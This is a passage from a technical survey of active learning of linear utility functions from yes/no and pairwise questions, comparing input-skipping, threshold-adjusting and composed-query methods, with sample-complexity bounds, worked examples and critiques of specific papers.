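The noise that Chen and colleagues study corresponds to α = 1/2, which is just outside the range this guarantee covers because the denominator is zero there.

### Other rules for choosing inputs

The shrinking band comes from *Margin Based Active Learning* (Balcan, Broder and Zhang, 2007), which used it for evenly spread inputs and boundaries through the centre. Chen and colleagues extended it to boundaries with an intercept and to somewhat uneven inputs. Hanneke points out that the gain Balcan and colleagues proved relied on knowing certain noise parameters.

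Wang and Singh removed that requirement for boundaries through the centre. Their learner divides a fixed budget of T answers equally among ½·log₂T rounds. After each round, it reduces the angle within which the next classifier must lie by a constant factor, without estimating how noisy the answers are. This angle may eventually become too small to include the best classifier, but by then the later rounds can move the line only slightly, and Wang and Singh prove that the final excess error still has the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. They left open whether a learner can do the same when given a target error instead of a budget.

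Disagreement-based methods adapt the rule of Cohn and colleagues to noisy answers. The learner keeps every classifier that is not clearly worse than the best one found so far, and asks about an input whenever any two of them disagree on it. These methods work for any family of classifiers and do not require the inputs to be distributed nearly uniformly.

Disagreement-based methods can ask too many questions when the number of features, d, is large. If the learner knows the boundary's direction to within an angle θ, some remaining classifier disagrees with the current one at almost any input within a distance of about θ from the boundary. But any particular tilt of size θ moves the boundary by only about θ/√d at a typical input. The learner therefore only needs to ask about inputs in a band of roughly that width around the boundary, as Wang and Singh do. By their comparison, the bound for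 a leading disagreement-based method requires about √d times as many answers as theirs. Chen and colleagues make their band proportional to θ, which accounts for one of the three factors of d in their theorem.

### Could another method need fewer answers?

Wang and Singh also prove a lower bound. Under coin-flip noise, any learner that collects T answers has a worst-case average error in the direction of at least order √(d/T). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes at least order d/ε² answers, even if the learner can compose its own inputs. They prove this by constructing a set of possible boundaries, exponentially many in d, that all lie within a small angle of one another. As with a single threshold, only answers about inputs near these boundaries help tell them apart, and each answer gives little information.

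The noise in this construction varies from input to input, so the bound does not directly cover the narrower assumption that Chen and colleagues make. They leave open whether their algorithm is optimal. However, logistic noise satisfies their assumption and gives a lower bound for their measure of error. With a logistic curve of standard width, an answer about an input x gives at most 1/4 of a unit of Fisher information about the weights, and only about their component in the direction of x. Together, n answers give at most n/4 units across d directions, an average of n/(4d) per direction. The variance in each direction is at least about one over the information about that direction, so the squared error summed over all directions is at least about 4d²/n in the worst case.

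Reaching an error of ε therefore takes at least on the order of d²/ε² answers, even for a learner that knows the noise formula and can compose its inputs. Under these assumptions, no method can improve on 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. The best possible power of d is still unknown. The lower bound has d², Theorem 1 states d³, and the corrected proof of Theorem 1 supports d⁴.

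## How much is skipping worth?

Skipping helps most when looking at an input takes little effort and the question has no adjustable threshold. If the learner can set a new threshold for each input, it can reach the 1/ε² rate without skipping. The published comparison of learners with and without skipping omits this option.

### When looking at an input has a cost

Suppose looking at an input and skipping it takes a fraction s of the effort of getting an answer. If it takes six minutes to screen a trial volunteer and an hour to treat one, s is 0.1. According to Chen and colleagues, the active learner's total effort is on the order of 1/ε² + s/ε³, compared with at least 1/ε³ for a learner that has to ask about every input. The table gives the total effort at ε = 0.05, in units of one answer, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features.

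| Cost of a skipped input (s) | Active learner | Passive learner | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 8,000 | 20 times |
| 0.01 | 480 | 8,000 | 17 times |
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 8,000 | 6.7 times |
| 1 | 8,400 | 8,000 | none |

The passive learner's cost divided by the active learner's is 1/(ε + s), so active learning reduces the cost by at most a factor of 1/s. A laboratory with s = 0.1 saves at most a factor of 10, however accurate an estimate it needs. Once ε is well below s, the active learner spends most of its budget on skipped inputs, and its total cost grows as 1/ε³, like the passive learner's.

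These figures make skipping look better than the full bounds do. With d features, Theorem 1's bound is d³/ε² answers, while the passive bound is d/ε³. The first is smaller only if ε is below 1/d², which is 0.01 for ten features. At larger ε, the theorem doesn't show that skipping helps, but it may still help, since Theorem 1 is probably loose.

The number of answers a passive learner needs also depends on what it can assume about the noise. If the noise is independent of the input, a passive learner can find the weights with about 1/ε² answers, and only the intercept may take 1/ε³. The twentyfold saving applies to a learner that can't assume this independence.

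### What the simulations measured

Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, using the planner's settings extended to more features. They added the length of the error vector for the weights to the size of the error in the intercept, and averaged the total over 200 runs per setting. The main comparison used 2, 5 and 10 features according to the text, but 2, 3 and 5 according to the plot's caption. This mismatch appears in both the preprint and the published version.

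They plotted the error against the number of answers, n, on logarithmic scales, where an error that shrinks as 1/√n gives a line with a slope of −0.5. The active learner's slopes were very close to −0.5, as Theorem 1 predicts. The baseline's slopes were between −0.17 and −0.31. It improved more slowly than a learner that needs 1/ε³ answers to reach an error of ε, which would have a slope of −0.33.

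Another test limited the supply of inputs and gave the learner 0.5, 1 or 2 million answers. When the spare inputs ran out, the active learner had to ask about everything that arrived. The error still fell substantially when the learner skipped only 0.5 to 1 inputs per answer, although in theory the number of skips needed per answer grows as 1/ε. A laboratory with few volunteers may therefore get a good part of the benefit by turning away one in three.

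### Was the baseline a fair opponent?

The baseline becomes passive only after running the active learner's search for balanced thresholds. It then asks about every arriving input, using each of the two thresholds for half of its remaining answers. Chen and colleagues included the search because a passive learner with badly placed thresholds learned very little. The gap would therefore be wider against a survey already run at arbitrary thresholds.

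But the search also leaves the two thresholds close together, which magnifies errors in the scale. An analyst planning a passive survey could avoid this by spacing the thresholds farther apart or varying them from question to question.

The choice of model probably hurt the baseline more than the active learner. Both learners fitted logistic regression, which assumes that the chance of a yes follows an S-shaped curve. With uniform noise, the chance actually rises in a straight line until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The mismatch hardly matters inside the active learner's narrow band, but the baseline has to fit the curve to the whole disc. Collecting more answers does not remove the mismatch.

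In a rough calculation for the planner, the fitted boundaries end up about 0.8 percent too far from the centre, so the estimated scale settles near 1.98 instead of 2. With five features it settles near 1.97. If the thresholds are 0.35 apart, the baseline's average error with two features should be about 0.04 after 100,000 answers and 0.02 after 2 million. The average slope is then about −0.25, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues report. With the right noise formula it would be −0.5. The baseline's shallow slopes may therefore come from a wrong noise formula, so they are weak evidence that passive learning needs 1/ε³ answers.

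Without the mismatch, skipping should save few answers in this design because the noise is wide. At b = 2.5, 61 percent of projects are close enough to the boundary that the planner's answer is uncertain, and logistic regression learns from all of them. By the end of round 3 in the previous section's example, the active learner had looked at about 8,300 projects and collected 2,232 answers, and its boundary was typically off by 1.5 degrees. A passive logistic fit to 2,232 answers would be off by about 1.2 degrees, slightly less because it uses every answer, while the active learner's last fit uses only the 1,082 from the final round.

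Skipping would look better with narrower noise, which makes most answers predictable, or with noise that varies from input to input, but the simulations include neither.

### Moving the threshold to the input

Chen and colleagues also consider a learner that can choose its thresholds but must ask about every input. They suggest this learner would need about as many answers as a passive one. Only a share of inputs proportional to ε lies within ε of any given boundary, and changing the threshold only shifts the boundary sideways. They argue that adjusting the threshold therefore cannot bring a random input arbitrarily close to a boundary the learner doesn't know.

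The argument works if the learner has to fix the threshold before the input arrives. But in the paper's setting, the learner sees the input first, so it can choose a threshold that puts the boundary at the input. For the project at (0.6, 0.2), worth about 3.63, asking with a threshold of 2.5 is useless because the planner always says yes, but with a threshold of 3.6 the chance of a yes is 52 percent. The learner doesn't know the project's exact worth, but it can use its current estimate as the threshold, and the better the estimate, the closer the input will be to the boundary.

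The simplest way to use this is to correct the estimate a little after each answer:

1. Look at the next input x and compute its estimated value, using the current weights and intercept.
2. Ask whether the input is worth at least that much.
3. After a yes, add γ·x/2 to the weights and subtract γ/2 from μ, where γ is a small step size. After a no, do the opposite.
4. At the end, report the average of the estimates, leaving out the early ones if γ stayed the same throughout.

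Suppose the current weights are (1, 1), μ is −2 and γ is 0.2. The estimate for the project at (0.6, 0.2) is 2.8, which is too low, and the planner says yes with 92 percent probability. After a yes, the weights become (1.06, 1.02) and μ becomes −2.1, which raises the estimate for this project to 2.94. A no would have lowered it by the same amount. On average the steps go in the right direction because the more likely answer corrects the error.

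This procedure is a form of median regression, which looks for the weights and intercept with the smallest average absolute error. Normally, the learner would see each noisy value v(x) + ξ. But the gradient of the absolute error depends only on whether that value is above or below the estimate, which the planner's answer reveals. The learner can therefore take the same steps as if it had seen the values.

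### How many answers would this take?

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Distribution Theory and Efficient Large-Scale Inference for Online Quantile Regression*, studied these steps for data that arrive one at a time. They had streams of recorded values in mind, not yes/no questions, but their update uses only whether the value lies below the current prediction. They prove that for large n, if the average leaves out a negligible share of early steps, its errors have covariance

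A⁻¹SA⁻¹/n,

where A is the average of f(0)·xxᵀ, S is a quarter of the average of xxᵀ, and f(0) is the noise density at zero. This is the same accuracy as a median regression on all the recorded values at once.

For evenly spread inputs in the unit ball, the average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix divided by d + 2. The planner's noise has f(0) = 1/2. Each weight therefore has a variance of (d + 2)/n, and the squared error summed over all the weights averages

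d(d + 2)/n.

With two features this is 8/n, so reducing the root-mean-square error in the weights to 0.05 takes about 3,200 answers. The intercept has a variance of 1/n, so its typical error after 3,200 answers is 0.018. The report's main standard is a utility-estimation error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent probability. Meeting it takes about 3,500 answers, and halving the error takes four times as many.

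By comparison, a passive learner that counts mistakes needs about 57,000 answers to reach this accuracy on the direction of the weights alone. The search for balanced thresholds takes about 26,000 answers before the skipping method starts.

The 3,200 is a calculation from a large-sample formula, not a simulation result, and it leaves out the first few hundred answers that the learner needs to get away from a bad starting point. The formula also requires several conditions:

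- The utility function is linear, and the noise has a median of zero for every input.
- The noise density is positive at zero and does not jump there.
- The inputs vary in every direction and are not too prone to extreme values.
- The step size shrinks as the planned number of answers grows, but slowly enough for the estimate to recover from its starting point.

The last condition needs care. Wei and colleagues give an example in which a learner keeps the step size constant during a run and averages all its estimates. The average has a bias of at least 0.1/√n for every constant step size up to 0.1, so the bias never becomes negligible compared with the random error. The learner can fix this by discarding the early estimates or by reducing the step size during the run, as in the classic averaging method of Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky.

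The noise can vary between inputs, and the learner doesn't need to know its shape. Under these conditions, a passive learner with fixed thresholds needs d/ε³ answers. The intercept is the slow part for a passive learner, but the steps also find it at the 1/ε² rate without assuming symmetric noise, because nearly all the questions are close to the point where yes and no are equally likely.

With logistic noise, the steps have a squared error of 4d(d + 2)/n, close to the previous section's lower bound of about 4d²/n for any learner. Their dependence on both ε and d is therefore the best possible once ε is small enough for the large-sample formula to hold. This removes the gap between d² and the d³ in Theorem 1.

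Skipping can still reduce the number of answers needed in this setting, but by a factor of at most (d + 2)/d, which is 2 with two features and 1.2 with ten. It helps here for a different reason, which is that answers about inputs far from the centre give more information about the weights. If the learner asked only about projects more than 0.9 from the centre of the disc, it would need about 1,800 answers instead of 3,200, but it would have to look at about 9,300 projects. Skipping the other projects is worthwhile if s is below about 0.19.

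### Support from the one-value problem

Statisticians have worked out in detail the simplest case, which has one unknown value and no features. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, set the threshold at the current estimate, move the estimate up or down after each answer, and average the results. The squared error is about 1/(4f(0)²n). For a class of symmetric noise that includes the bell curve, they prove that no other way of choosing yes/no questions does better in large samples. With bell-curve noise, the learner needs only 57 percent more answers than if it saw the noisy values themselves, so a yes or no at the right threshold carries a large part of the information in each value.

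Uniform noise, like the planner's, falls outside that class. Kipnis and Duchi show that with such noise a learner can make its error shrink nearly as fast as n^(−3/4) by looking for the threshold at which the answer stops being certain. The constants in their bound are so large that the faster rate would not matter for any realistic number of questions.

A learner that knows the noise formula can adjust the threshold once instead of after every answer. It asks a small first batch of questions at a guessed threshold, estimates the value from the answers, and asks all the remaining questions at that estimate. Kipnis and Duchi prove that this is just as accurate in large samples as adjusting after every answer. Their simulations with bell-curve noise used about √n answers for the first batch, or 100 out of 10,000. With several features, the equivalent would be a pilot survey followed by a main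 survey with a separate threshold for each case. This would suit settings where people answer in parallel and the learner can't wait for each reply.

### Random thresholds

Even a learner that never adjusts its questions can get the 1/ε² rate if its thresholds vary enough. Kipnis and Duchi prove this for one value when the noise formula is known. Another approach works for several features and doesn't need the formula.

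The planner's noisy values always lie between −0.5 and 5.5. Suppose the learner draws every threshold at random from that range and records 5.5 for a yes and −0.5 for a no. A project whose noisy value is 2.5 gets a yes half the time, so its recorded numbers average 2.5. For any other value in the range, the average also equals the noisy value. Each recorded number is therefore a very noisy but unbiased measurement, and the learner can fit the weights by ordinary least squares, as if it had asked the planner for a number.

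Reaching a root-mean-square error of 0.05 in the weights takes, by calculation, about 24,500 answers, nearly eight times as many as with thresholds at the current estimate. Halving that error takes four times as many answers. The learner must know the range of the noisy values, and the noise must have a mean of zero for every input, rather than a median of zero. The method needs no skipping and no feedback from earlier answers, so it is passive by the definition used here. An organisation could use it in a questionnaire without software that reacts to replies.

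### What contextual search already does

In contextual search, the pricing problem described at the start, the learner has always been able to see the features before naming a price. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) divides the methods for this problem into two families.

The first method extends bisection. The learner keeps the set of weight vectors that fit the answers so far. When an input arrives, the learner computes the range of values these vectors give the input. If the range is narrower than ε, the learner already knows the value well enough. Otherwise it asks at a threshold that cuts the set into two substantial parts and discards the part the answer rules out. The best method of this kind is off by more than ε on at most O(d·log(d/ε)) inputs, even if an opponent chooses their order.

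Like ordinary bisection, these methods can fail after a single wrong answer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues extend theirs to random noise, but only if the noise is tiny. For two features, ε = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, their condition limits the noise's standard deviation to about 0.00014, while the standard deviation of the planner's noise is 0.58.

The second family uses regression and can handle ordinary noise. Its methods assume that inputs arrive at random, and they set aside some rounds for exploration, in which the price doesn't depend on the features. A seller loses money in those rounds, so pricing researchers work hard to limit them. This loss doesn't arise in a study whose only goal is an accurate estimate.

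Krishnamurthy and colleagues also give a much simpler method, almost the same as the steps above. It never skips an input. Each time, it asks at the current estimate and moves the weights a step in the direction of the answer. They prove that its total absolute error over T rounds is at most of order √T, plus the number of rounds with a corrupted answer. The average error per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so reaching an average error of ε takes about 1/ε² answers.

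This result supports the idea but doesn't cover the planner, because it assumes that all the other answers are exact. With random noise, the same argument limits how much the average absolute error exceeds its minimum. Near the truth, that excess is proportional to the square of the error in the estimated value, so the argument alone would give a bound of only about 1/ε⁴ questions. Reducing this to 1/ε² requires the sharper analysis of averaging in Kipnis and Duchi and in Wei and colleagues.

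Published work covers each part of the method, but apparently no one has compared it with the skipping method of Chen and colleagues on the same data. A simulation comparing the two would be easy and useful.

Both of Chen and colleagues' motivating applications seem to allow a separate threshold for each input. In the radiotherapy trial, the laboratory recommends a dose after seeing the volunteer's profile. In the other, an expert judges whether an estimate of a task's difficulty is too high or too low, and the estimate can differ from task to task. In the trial, asking at the current estimate would also give every volunteer the dose the laboratory thinks is best, which is easier to justify than giving some a dose it expects to be wrong.

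### When the threshold cannot move

Often there is no threshold to adjust. A doctor decides whether to treat a patient, and a planning committee approves or rejects a project under its existing standard. The learner could ask the committee what it would do under a different standard, but the answer might not match what it would really do.

Comparisons between two given options have the same limitation. The answer shows which option the person values more, and the boundary is where the two are equally good. Money can sometimes serve as an adjustable threshold, as in "Would you take the first flat, or the second with €50 a month off the rent?", provided that the person's value for money is fairly steady over such amounts. Without an adjustable threshold, the learner can get near the boundary only by choosing carefully which pairs to ask about.

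In these cases, skipping can reduce the number of answers needed from 1/ε³ to 1/ε² if the shape of the noise is unknown. If the learner knows the noise formula, skipping reduces only the constant factor.

In the emergency-room example, skipping is the only option. Distinguishing two doctors whose thresholds differ by 0.05 took about 1,080 answers on borderline patients, or 21,600 on patients as they came in. To find 1,080 borderline patients, the learner has to look at all 21,600 records. If reading and skipping a record takes a hundredth of the effort of answering a question, the total effort is equivalent to about 1,290 answers, a 17-fold saving. If it takes a tenth, the total is about 3,130 answers, and the saving falls to 7-fold.

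## What does the learner gain by composing its own questions?

A learner that composes its own questions doesn't have to wait for a useful input. In the emergency-room example, it could write the borderline patient records it needs instead of searching for them among real ones. Composing questions can also reduce the number of answers the learner needs, but how much depends mostly on how reliable the answers are.

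### Halving the set of possible weights

Ge and colleagues give an algorithm for pairwise comparisons that the decision-maker answers without error. As before, the d weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the possible weight vectors form a flat set with d − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle when d is 3. The learner draws d − 1 perpendicular axes in this set and works along one axis at a time:

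1. Cut the remaining set through its middle, at right angles to the current axis.
2. Compose two options that are equally good for every weight vector on the cut.
3. Ask which option the decision-maker prefers, and discard the weights on the other side.
4. Repeat until the set is no wider than 2ε/√(d − 1) along this axis, then go on to the next axis.

The remaining weights then fit in a box with sides no longer than that. Half the box's diagonal is at most ε, so its centre is within ε of the true weights.

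Suppose the planner also cares about access by public transport, and the true weights are 0.6 for expected use, 0.3 for ease of upkeep and 0.1 for access. The first axis follows the weight on use, w1. To find out whether w1 is above t, the learner asks the planner to choose between a project with features (1 − t, 0, 0) and one with features (0, t, t). The projects are worth (1 − t)·w1 and t·(1 − w1), so the planner prefers the first exactly when w1 is above t. With ε = 0.05, the first axis takes five comparisons.

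| Question | Project A | Project B | Planner prefers | What remains for w1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | A | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | (0.25, 0, 0) | (0, 0.75, 0.75) | B | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.375, 0, 0) | (0, 0.625, 0.625) | B | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | (0.438, 0, 0) | (0, 0.563, 0.563) | A | 0.563 to 0.625 |
| 5 | (0.406, 0, 0) | (0, 0.594, 0.594) | A | 0.594 to 0.625 |

The second axis is the difference between the other two weights, which must now lie between −0.41 and 0.41. Four more comparisons narrow it to between 0.152 and 0.203. After nine answers in total, the midpoints of the two ranges give weights of 0.609, 0.284 and 0.106, about 0.02 from the true ones.

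By Theorem 9, the procedure needs O(d·log(√d/ε)) comparisons. For ten features and ε = 0.05, it needs at most 54. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) show in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that any method needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) comparisons, so little improvement is possible.

Because every pair is a trade-off, the learner also avoids the uninformative pairs in which one option is better on every feature. But it has to find an option with the features it has chosen. This is easy when an option is a list of ratings, but it can be hard when a neural network computes the features from a text.

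### What repetition costs

Like ordinary bisection, this algorithm can fail after a single wrong answer. In simulations with six features and exact answers, Zilberstein and colleagues found that it needed about as few comparisons as the best other method. When they added noise, its error grew the most. Their own algorithm, a hybrid of two methods, had 30 percent less error.

Ge and colleagues deal with noise by asking each question T times. If one option has a clear majority, the learner trusts it and halves the set. If the vote is close, the true weights probably lie near the cut, so the learner stores the cut and goes on to the next axis. Let F(z) be the chance of choosing an option whose utility is higher by z, and let p₀ = F(ε/√(d − 1)). The vote counts as close if it is within T(p₀ − 1/2)/2 of an even split. For a chance of at most η of a wrong verdict on one question, the proof requires

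T ≥ 4·log(1/η)/(p₀ − 1/2)².

Under Bradley–Terry noise, F is the logistic function, which is approximately 1/2 + z/4 for small z. Therefore p₀ − 1/2 ≈ ε/(4√(d − 1)), and

1/(p₀ − 1/2)² ≈ 16(d − 1)/ε².

The number of repetitions of each question grows as d/ε². Multiplying by the number of different questions gives d²/ε² answers in total, up to logarithmic factors. Theorem 10 states a smaller total because it omits the number of different questions, which its proof includes. In Corollary 11, Ge and colleagues derive a bound that grows only as √d/ε, and they say it is much better than the bound for passive maximum likelihood. The substitution above shows that this doesn't follow. The total of d²/ε² has the same power of ε as the bound for maximum likelihood on well-spread data, and a higher power of d.

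In the three-feature example, the proof requires about 265,000 repetitions of each question, or 2.4 million answers, for 95 percent confidence. By a large-sample calculation, passive maximum likelihood would need about 59,000 answers if the features were spread evenly and independently. Both numbers are large because utilities range only from 0 to 1, so the decision-maker chooses even the best possible option over the worst only 73 percent of the time.

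A learner that composes its own questions can do better by still using maximum likelihood but choosing informative pairs. It could compare (1, 1, 0) with (0, 0, 1), and also use the two similar pairs that set a different feature against the other two. The two inputs in each pair differ as much as possible on every feature, and about 7,700 answers split equally among the three pairs would be enough. Halving the error would still take four times as many answers. The 1/ε² lower bounds noted earlier for this kind of noise also apply to learners that compose their inputs.

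With noisy answers, then, the main gain is that the learner can make sure its questions vary in every direction, rather than depending on the data it happens to get. Maximum likelihood needs this variation, and in the simulations in *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), reaching a given accuracy took fewer questions when they varied this way.

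An advantage of majority voting is that the learner doesn't need the noise formula, only how fast answers become more reliable as the difference in utility between the two options grows. But the method treats the noise in each repeated answer as independent, and a person who remembers the question may repeat their first answer.

### When composing makes learning exponentially easier

The gains are much larger when answers are exact or nearly so. One example is a classifier that gives one of its two answers to only a small share p of inputs. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* explains why a learner that chooses from a pool then needs roughly d/p answers, as mentioned earlier. With many features, the inputs in the pool lie nearly at right angles to one another, so finding one input with the rare answer reveals little about where the next one is. The learner therefore needs about 1/p answers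 to find each of roughly d such inputs.

A composing learner pays this price once and then builds its questions around the few rare inputs it has found. Theorem 1.2 of the same paper gives the number of answers, up to logarithmic factors, as

min{1/p, 1/ε} + d·polylog(1/ε),

where polylog means some power of the logarithm. Inputs follow a standard bell curve in d dimensions. With d = 100 and p = 0.01, d/p is 10,000, while 1/p + d is only 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. If existing records already contain a few rare inputs, even the first term disappears.

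Under the theorem, the learner's error rate is at most a constant times the best classifier's, plus ε. The best classifier for the planner has an error rate of 15.6 percent, and a constant multiple of that is far too weak a bound to determine the weights. The result is useful mainly for decision-makers who rarely make mistakes.

Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, assume exact answers and allow any distribution of inputs. For linear classifiers with two features, they report that composing inputs instead of choosing them from a pool reduces the number of answers needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The pool that requires 1/ε answers resembles Dasgupta's circle, where the learner may have to check the slices one by one.

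Composing questions helps because the allowed inputs fill a square. Any line that crosses the square leaves at least one corner on each side, so asking about the four corners finds both a yes and a no. The learner can then bisect along the edges to find where the line crosses them. Wang and Dughmi need a more careful proof because nearly all the inputs might lie close to the line. They show that a constant number of composed questions can always determine the answers for a constant fraction of the remaining inputs, and the learner repeats this until few are left.

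Composing questions gives no such gain when a person says yes only within an interval, such as a range of room temperatures. The interval may be very short and could be anywhere, and asking about points outside it doesn't help find it. The learner then needs on the order of 1/ε answers, whether or not it composes its own questions.

When the learner wants to know the answers for a finite set of inputs, the exponential gain means that a number of questions proportional to the logarithm of the set's size always suffices. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that this is possible only if a constant number of questions can always rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. They prove this only when the number of questions exceeds the logarithm by at most a constant. For finite families of classifiers, the number of questions needed to rule out the first half can grow with the size of the family.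 In one of their constructions, 20 questions identify any of 10,240 classifiers, but ruling out the first half takes at least five. They leave noisy answers to future work.

### Asking whether a lottery is acceptable

Three papers from 2026 study composed questions in which the made-up input could really occur. In these papers, a lottery is a mixture of options with stated probabilities. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, describe a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1 percent of risky prompts and refuses 15 percent of harmless requests. For the permissive version, these rates are 0.9 and 3 percent. Sending 55 percent of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one gives 0.46 percent harmful replies and 9.6 percent refusals. This mixture satisfies both a safety team that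 allows at most 0.5 percent harmful replies and a customer who allows at most 10 percent refusals, but neither version alone satisfies both.

In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), the learner proposes a mixture of options, and each person accepts it if its average utility reaches their threshold. The learner sees neither the utilities nor the thresholds. To find one person's acceptance boundary, it first asks about the corners, which here are the m pure options. If the person accepts some and rejects others, the learner mixes a rejected option with an accepted one and bisects to find the share at which the answer changes. In general, m − 1 of these shares determine the boundary.

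In one of their examples, a person values three options at 1, 0.6 and 0.2 and has a threshold of 0.6, so they accept the first two and reject the third. When the third option is mixed with the first, the answer changes to yes once the first option's share reaches 0.5. When the third is mixed with the second, the answer changes only when the second option's share reaches 1, because its value is exactly at the threshold. The boundary therefore passes through (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), and the person accepts a mixture exactly when 2·x1 + x2 ≥ 1, where x1 and x2 are the shares of the first two options.

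This takes O(m·log(1/ε)) questions per person. Choo and colleagues assume that all utilities and thresholds are multiples of ε, so ε is a grid spacing rather than an error, and exact recovery is possible. In simulations with ten options and a spacing of 1/32, Teh and Goldberg needed 109 questions per person. If up to a quarter of the answers were wrong at random, their majority-vote rule would repeat each question 63 times for 95 percent confidence. The rule requires an error rate below one half, so it doesn't cover answers that become equally likely to be yes or no at the boundary.

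The boundary doesn't reveal the scale of the utilities, for the same reason that a single threshold didn't. Teh and Goldberg therefore measure how badly a mixture fails a person by its distance from that person's boundary. They prove that finding the boundaries for all n people takes on the order of n·m·log(1/ε) questions in the worst case.

For some people, no number of questions is enough. Suppose someone accepts only the first of three options, and that option is exactly at the threshold. The person rejects every mixture that contains either of the other two, so the answers can't show whether the second option is worse than the third.

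### Finding an acceptable option without learning everyone's boundary

If the learner only needs to find a mixture that everyone accepts, most boundaries may not matter. In the deterministic method of Choo and colleagues, the learner proposes a mixture that satisfies the boundaries it has learned so far and asks the remaining people whether they accept it. When someone rejects it, the learner finds that person's boundary and proposes a new mixture.

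Suppose the learner needs a proposal that the person above and two others will all accept. The second and third people have utilities (0.2, 1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.2, 1) and thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3, respectively. The learner first proposes the first option alone. The first person accepts and the second rejects, so the learner finds the second person's boundary and proposes (0.375, 0.625, 0). The third person rejects this, so the learner finds the third person's boundary and proposes (0.297, 0.578, 0.125). All three accept, so the learner never has to find the first person's boundary.

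In the worst case this takes O(n² + n·m·log(1/ε)) questions, which is no better than learning everyone's boundary. A randomised version improves on this when there are many people and few options. It needs to learn only about min{n, m³·log n} boundaries on average, for an expected total of

O(n·m·log n + min{n, m³·log n}·m·log(1/ε)) questions.

With 10,000 people and three options, m³·log n is about 250, ignoring constants. This number is small because mixtures of m options have only m − 1 degrees of freedom, so the boundaries of at most m people are enough to determine the proposal or to prove that no mixture satisfies everyone. The learner still has to check everyone else, and Choo and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to n.

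Sometimes no mixture satisfies everyone. If a regulator in the chatbot example also limits harmful replies to 0.3 percent, at least 75 percent of conversations must go to the cautious version, but the customer accepts at most 58 percent. In such cases, Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, look for the mixture that the fewest people reject. They prove that if the learner picks people at random, the number it needs to ask for a given error, measured as a share of the population, doesn't depend on the population's size. In simulations with 500 people and three options, asking 120 of them led on average to fewer than ten more rejections than the best possible mixture. With three or more options, a deterministic method that asks only K of n people can end up with n − K more rejections than necessary, however it composes the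 questions.

Learning each person's boundary only roughly can also help. In the paper on distances, Teh and Goldberg divided 3,200 questions among people drawn from a simulated population of 1,000 with conflicting groups. Asking 80 people 40 questions each worked better than learning 20 people's boundaries exactly or asking 320 people ten questions each.

### Do made-up questions mean anything to people?

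The standard objection to composing questions comes from Baum and Lang's 1992 experiment with handwritten characters, which Bary (2015) describes in more detail in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*. The learner took two real images, such as a 5 and a 7, and needed to find where between them the label changed. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes labelling a series of blended images, so they let people scan through the blends with a mouse and click on the one at the edge of recognisability. Three methods that learned from ordinary labelled examples did better than this learner, as did a line drawn halfway between the two original images, which used no further human answers.

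Bary replies that finding the edge between two digits is an unnatural task and that other questions might suit people better. Baum and Lang's learner also did not use additional real examples. Later researchers tried changing real examples only slightly, or letting people answer "I don't know". Others have used computer models to compose the inputs, but this doesn't show that people can judge them. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018), for instance, tested composed sentences with a trained model instead of a human labeller.

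The objection is weaker for utility functions, because the planner can still understand a question at the boundary. The two projects are equally good there, so comparing them may be hard, but the question makes sense. An image halfway between a 5 and a 7 is neither digit, so it has no correct label.

Zilberstein and colleagues tested this with people in a heart-transplant study. Twenty-six members of academic communities compared hypothetical results of a national allocation policy, each described by six figures such as life years gained per donor and the share of patients surviving a year on the waiting list. The results didn't have to be achievable by any real policy. Participants could also answer "too close to call". The algorithm needed an average of 40 comparisons per person, ranging from 17 to 74.

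Each participant then answered ten random comparisons. The estimated utility function predicted 76 percent of these answers, or 80 percent when comparisons too close to call were excluded. So people can give fairly consistent answers to composed questions when the inputs are short lists of meaningful quantities. But the sample was small and left out people who quit, which they did after about eight questions on average. The test comparisons were also hypothetical, so they don't show how the participants would judge real policies.

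Composed questions also depend more on the assumption that utility is linear. Ge and colleagues' first question for the planner compares a project that scores zero on upkeep and access with one that scores zero on use. If the planner would never approve a project that nobody uses, the answer reflects that rule instead of the trade-off between ordinary projects. A learner that asks about some real inputs and skips the rest may need more answers, but it fits the utility function to projects the planner might see.

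## What if the answers are inconsistent, mistaken or strategic?

Nearly all the results so far assume that the decision-maker has a linear utility function and that errors are random and centred on zero. Real people press the wrong key, change their standards, disagree with one another and sometimes lie. Some of these problems only multiply the number of answers needed by a constant, but others leave an error that more answers will not remove.

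### Slips at a constant rate

Suppose the planner has firm views but misreads 5 percent of the questions, whatever the project. This is an example of Massart noise, where the error rate on any question is at most some β below one half. By Hanneke and Yang's bounds, such noise multiplies the number of answers needed by at most about 1/(1 − 2β)², ignoring logarithmic factors. This factor is 1.2 for β = 0.05, 4 for β = 0.25 and 2,500 for β = 0.49. The number of answers needed can therefore stay logarithmic in 1/ε, as it did for a single threshold. This is true even with several features if the inputs are spread evenly.

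Logarithmic rates fail when the error probability β approaches one half, as it does for the planner near the boundary. At a distance s from the boundary, 1 − 2β equals 2s, so the factor 1/(1 − 2β)² becomes 1/(4s²), and the rate returns to 1/ε².

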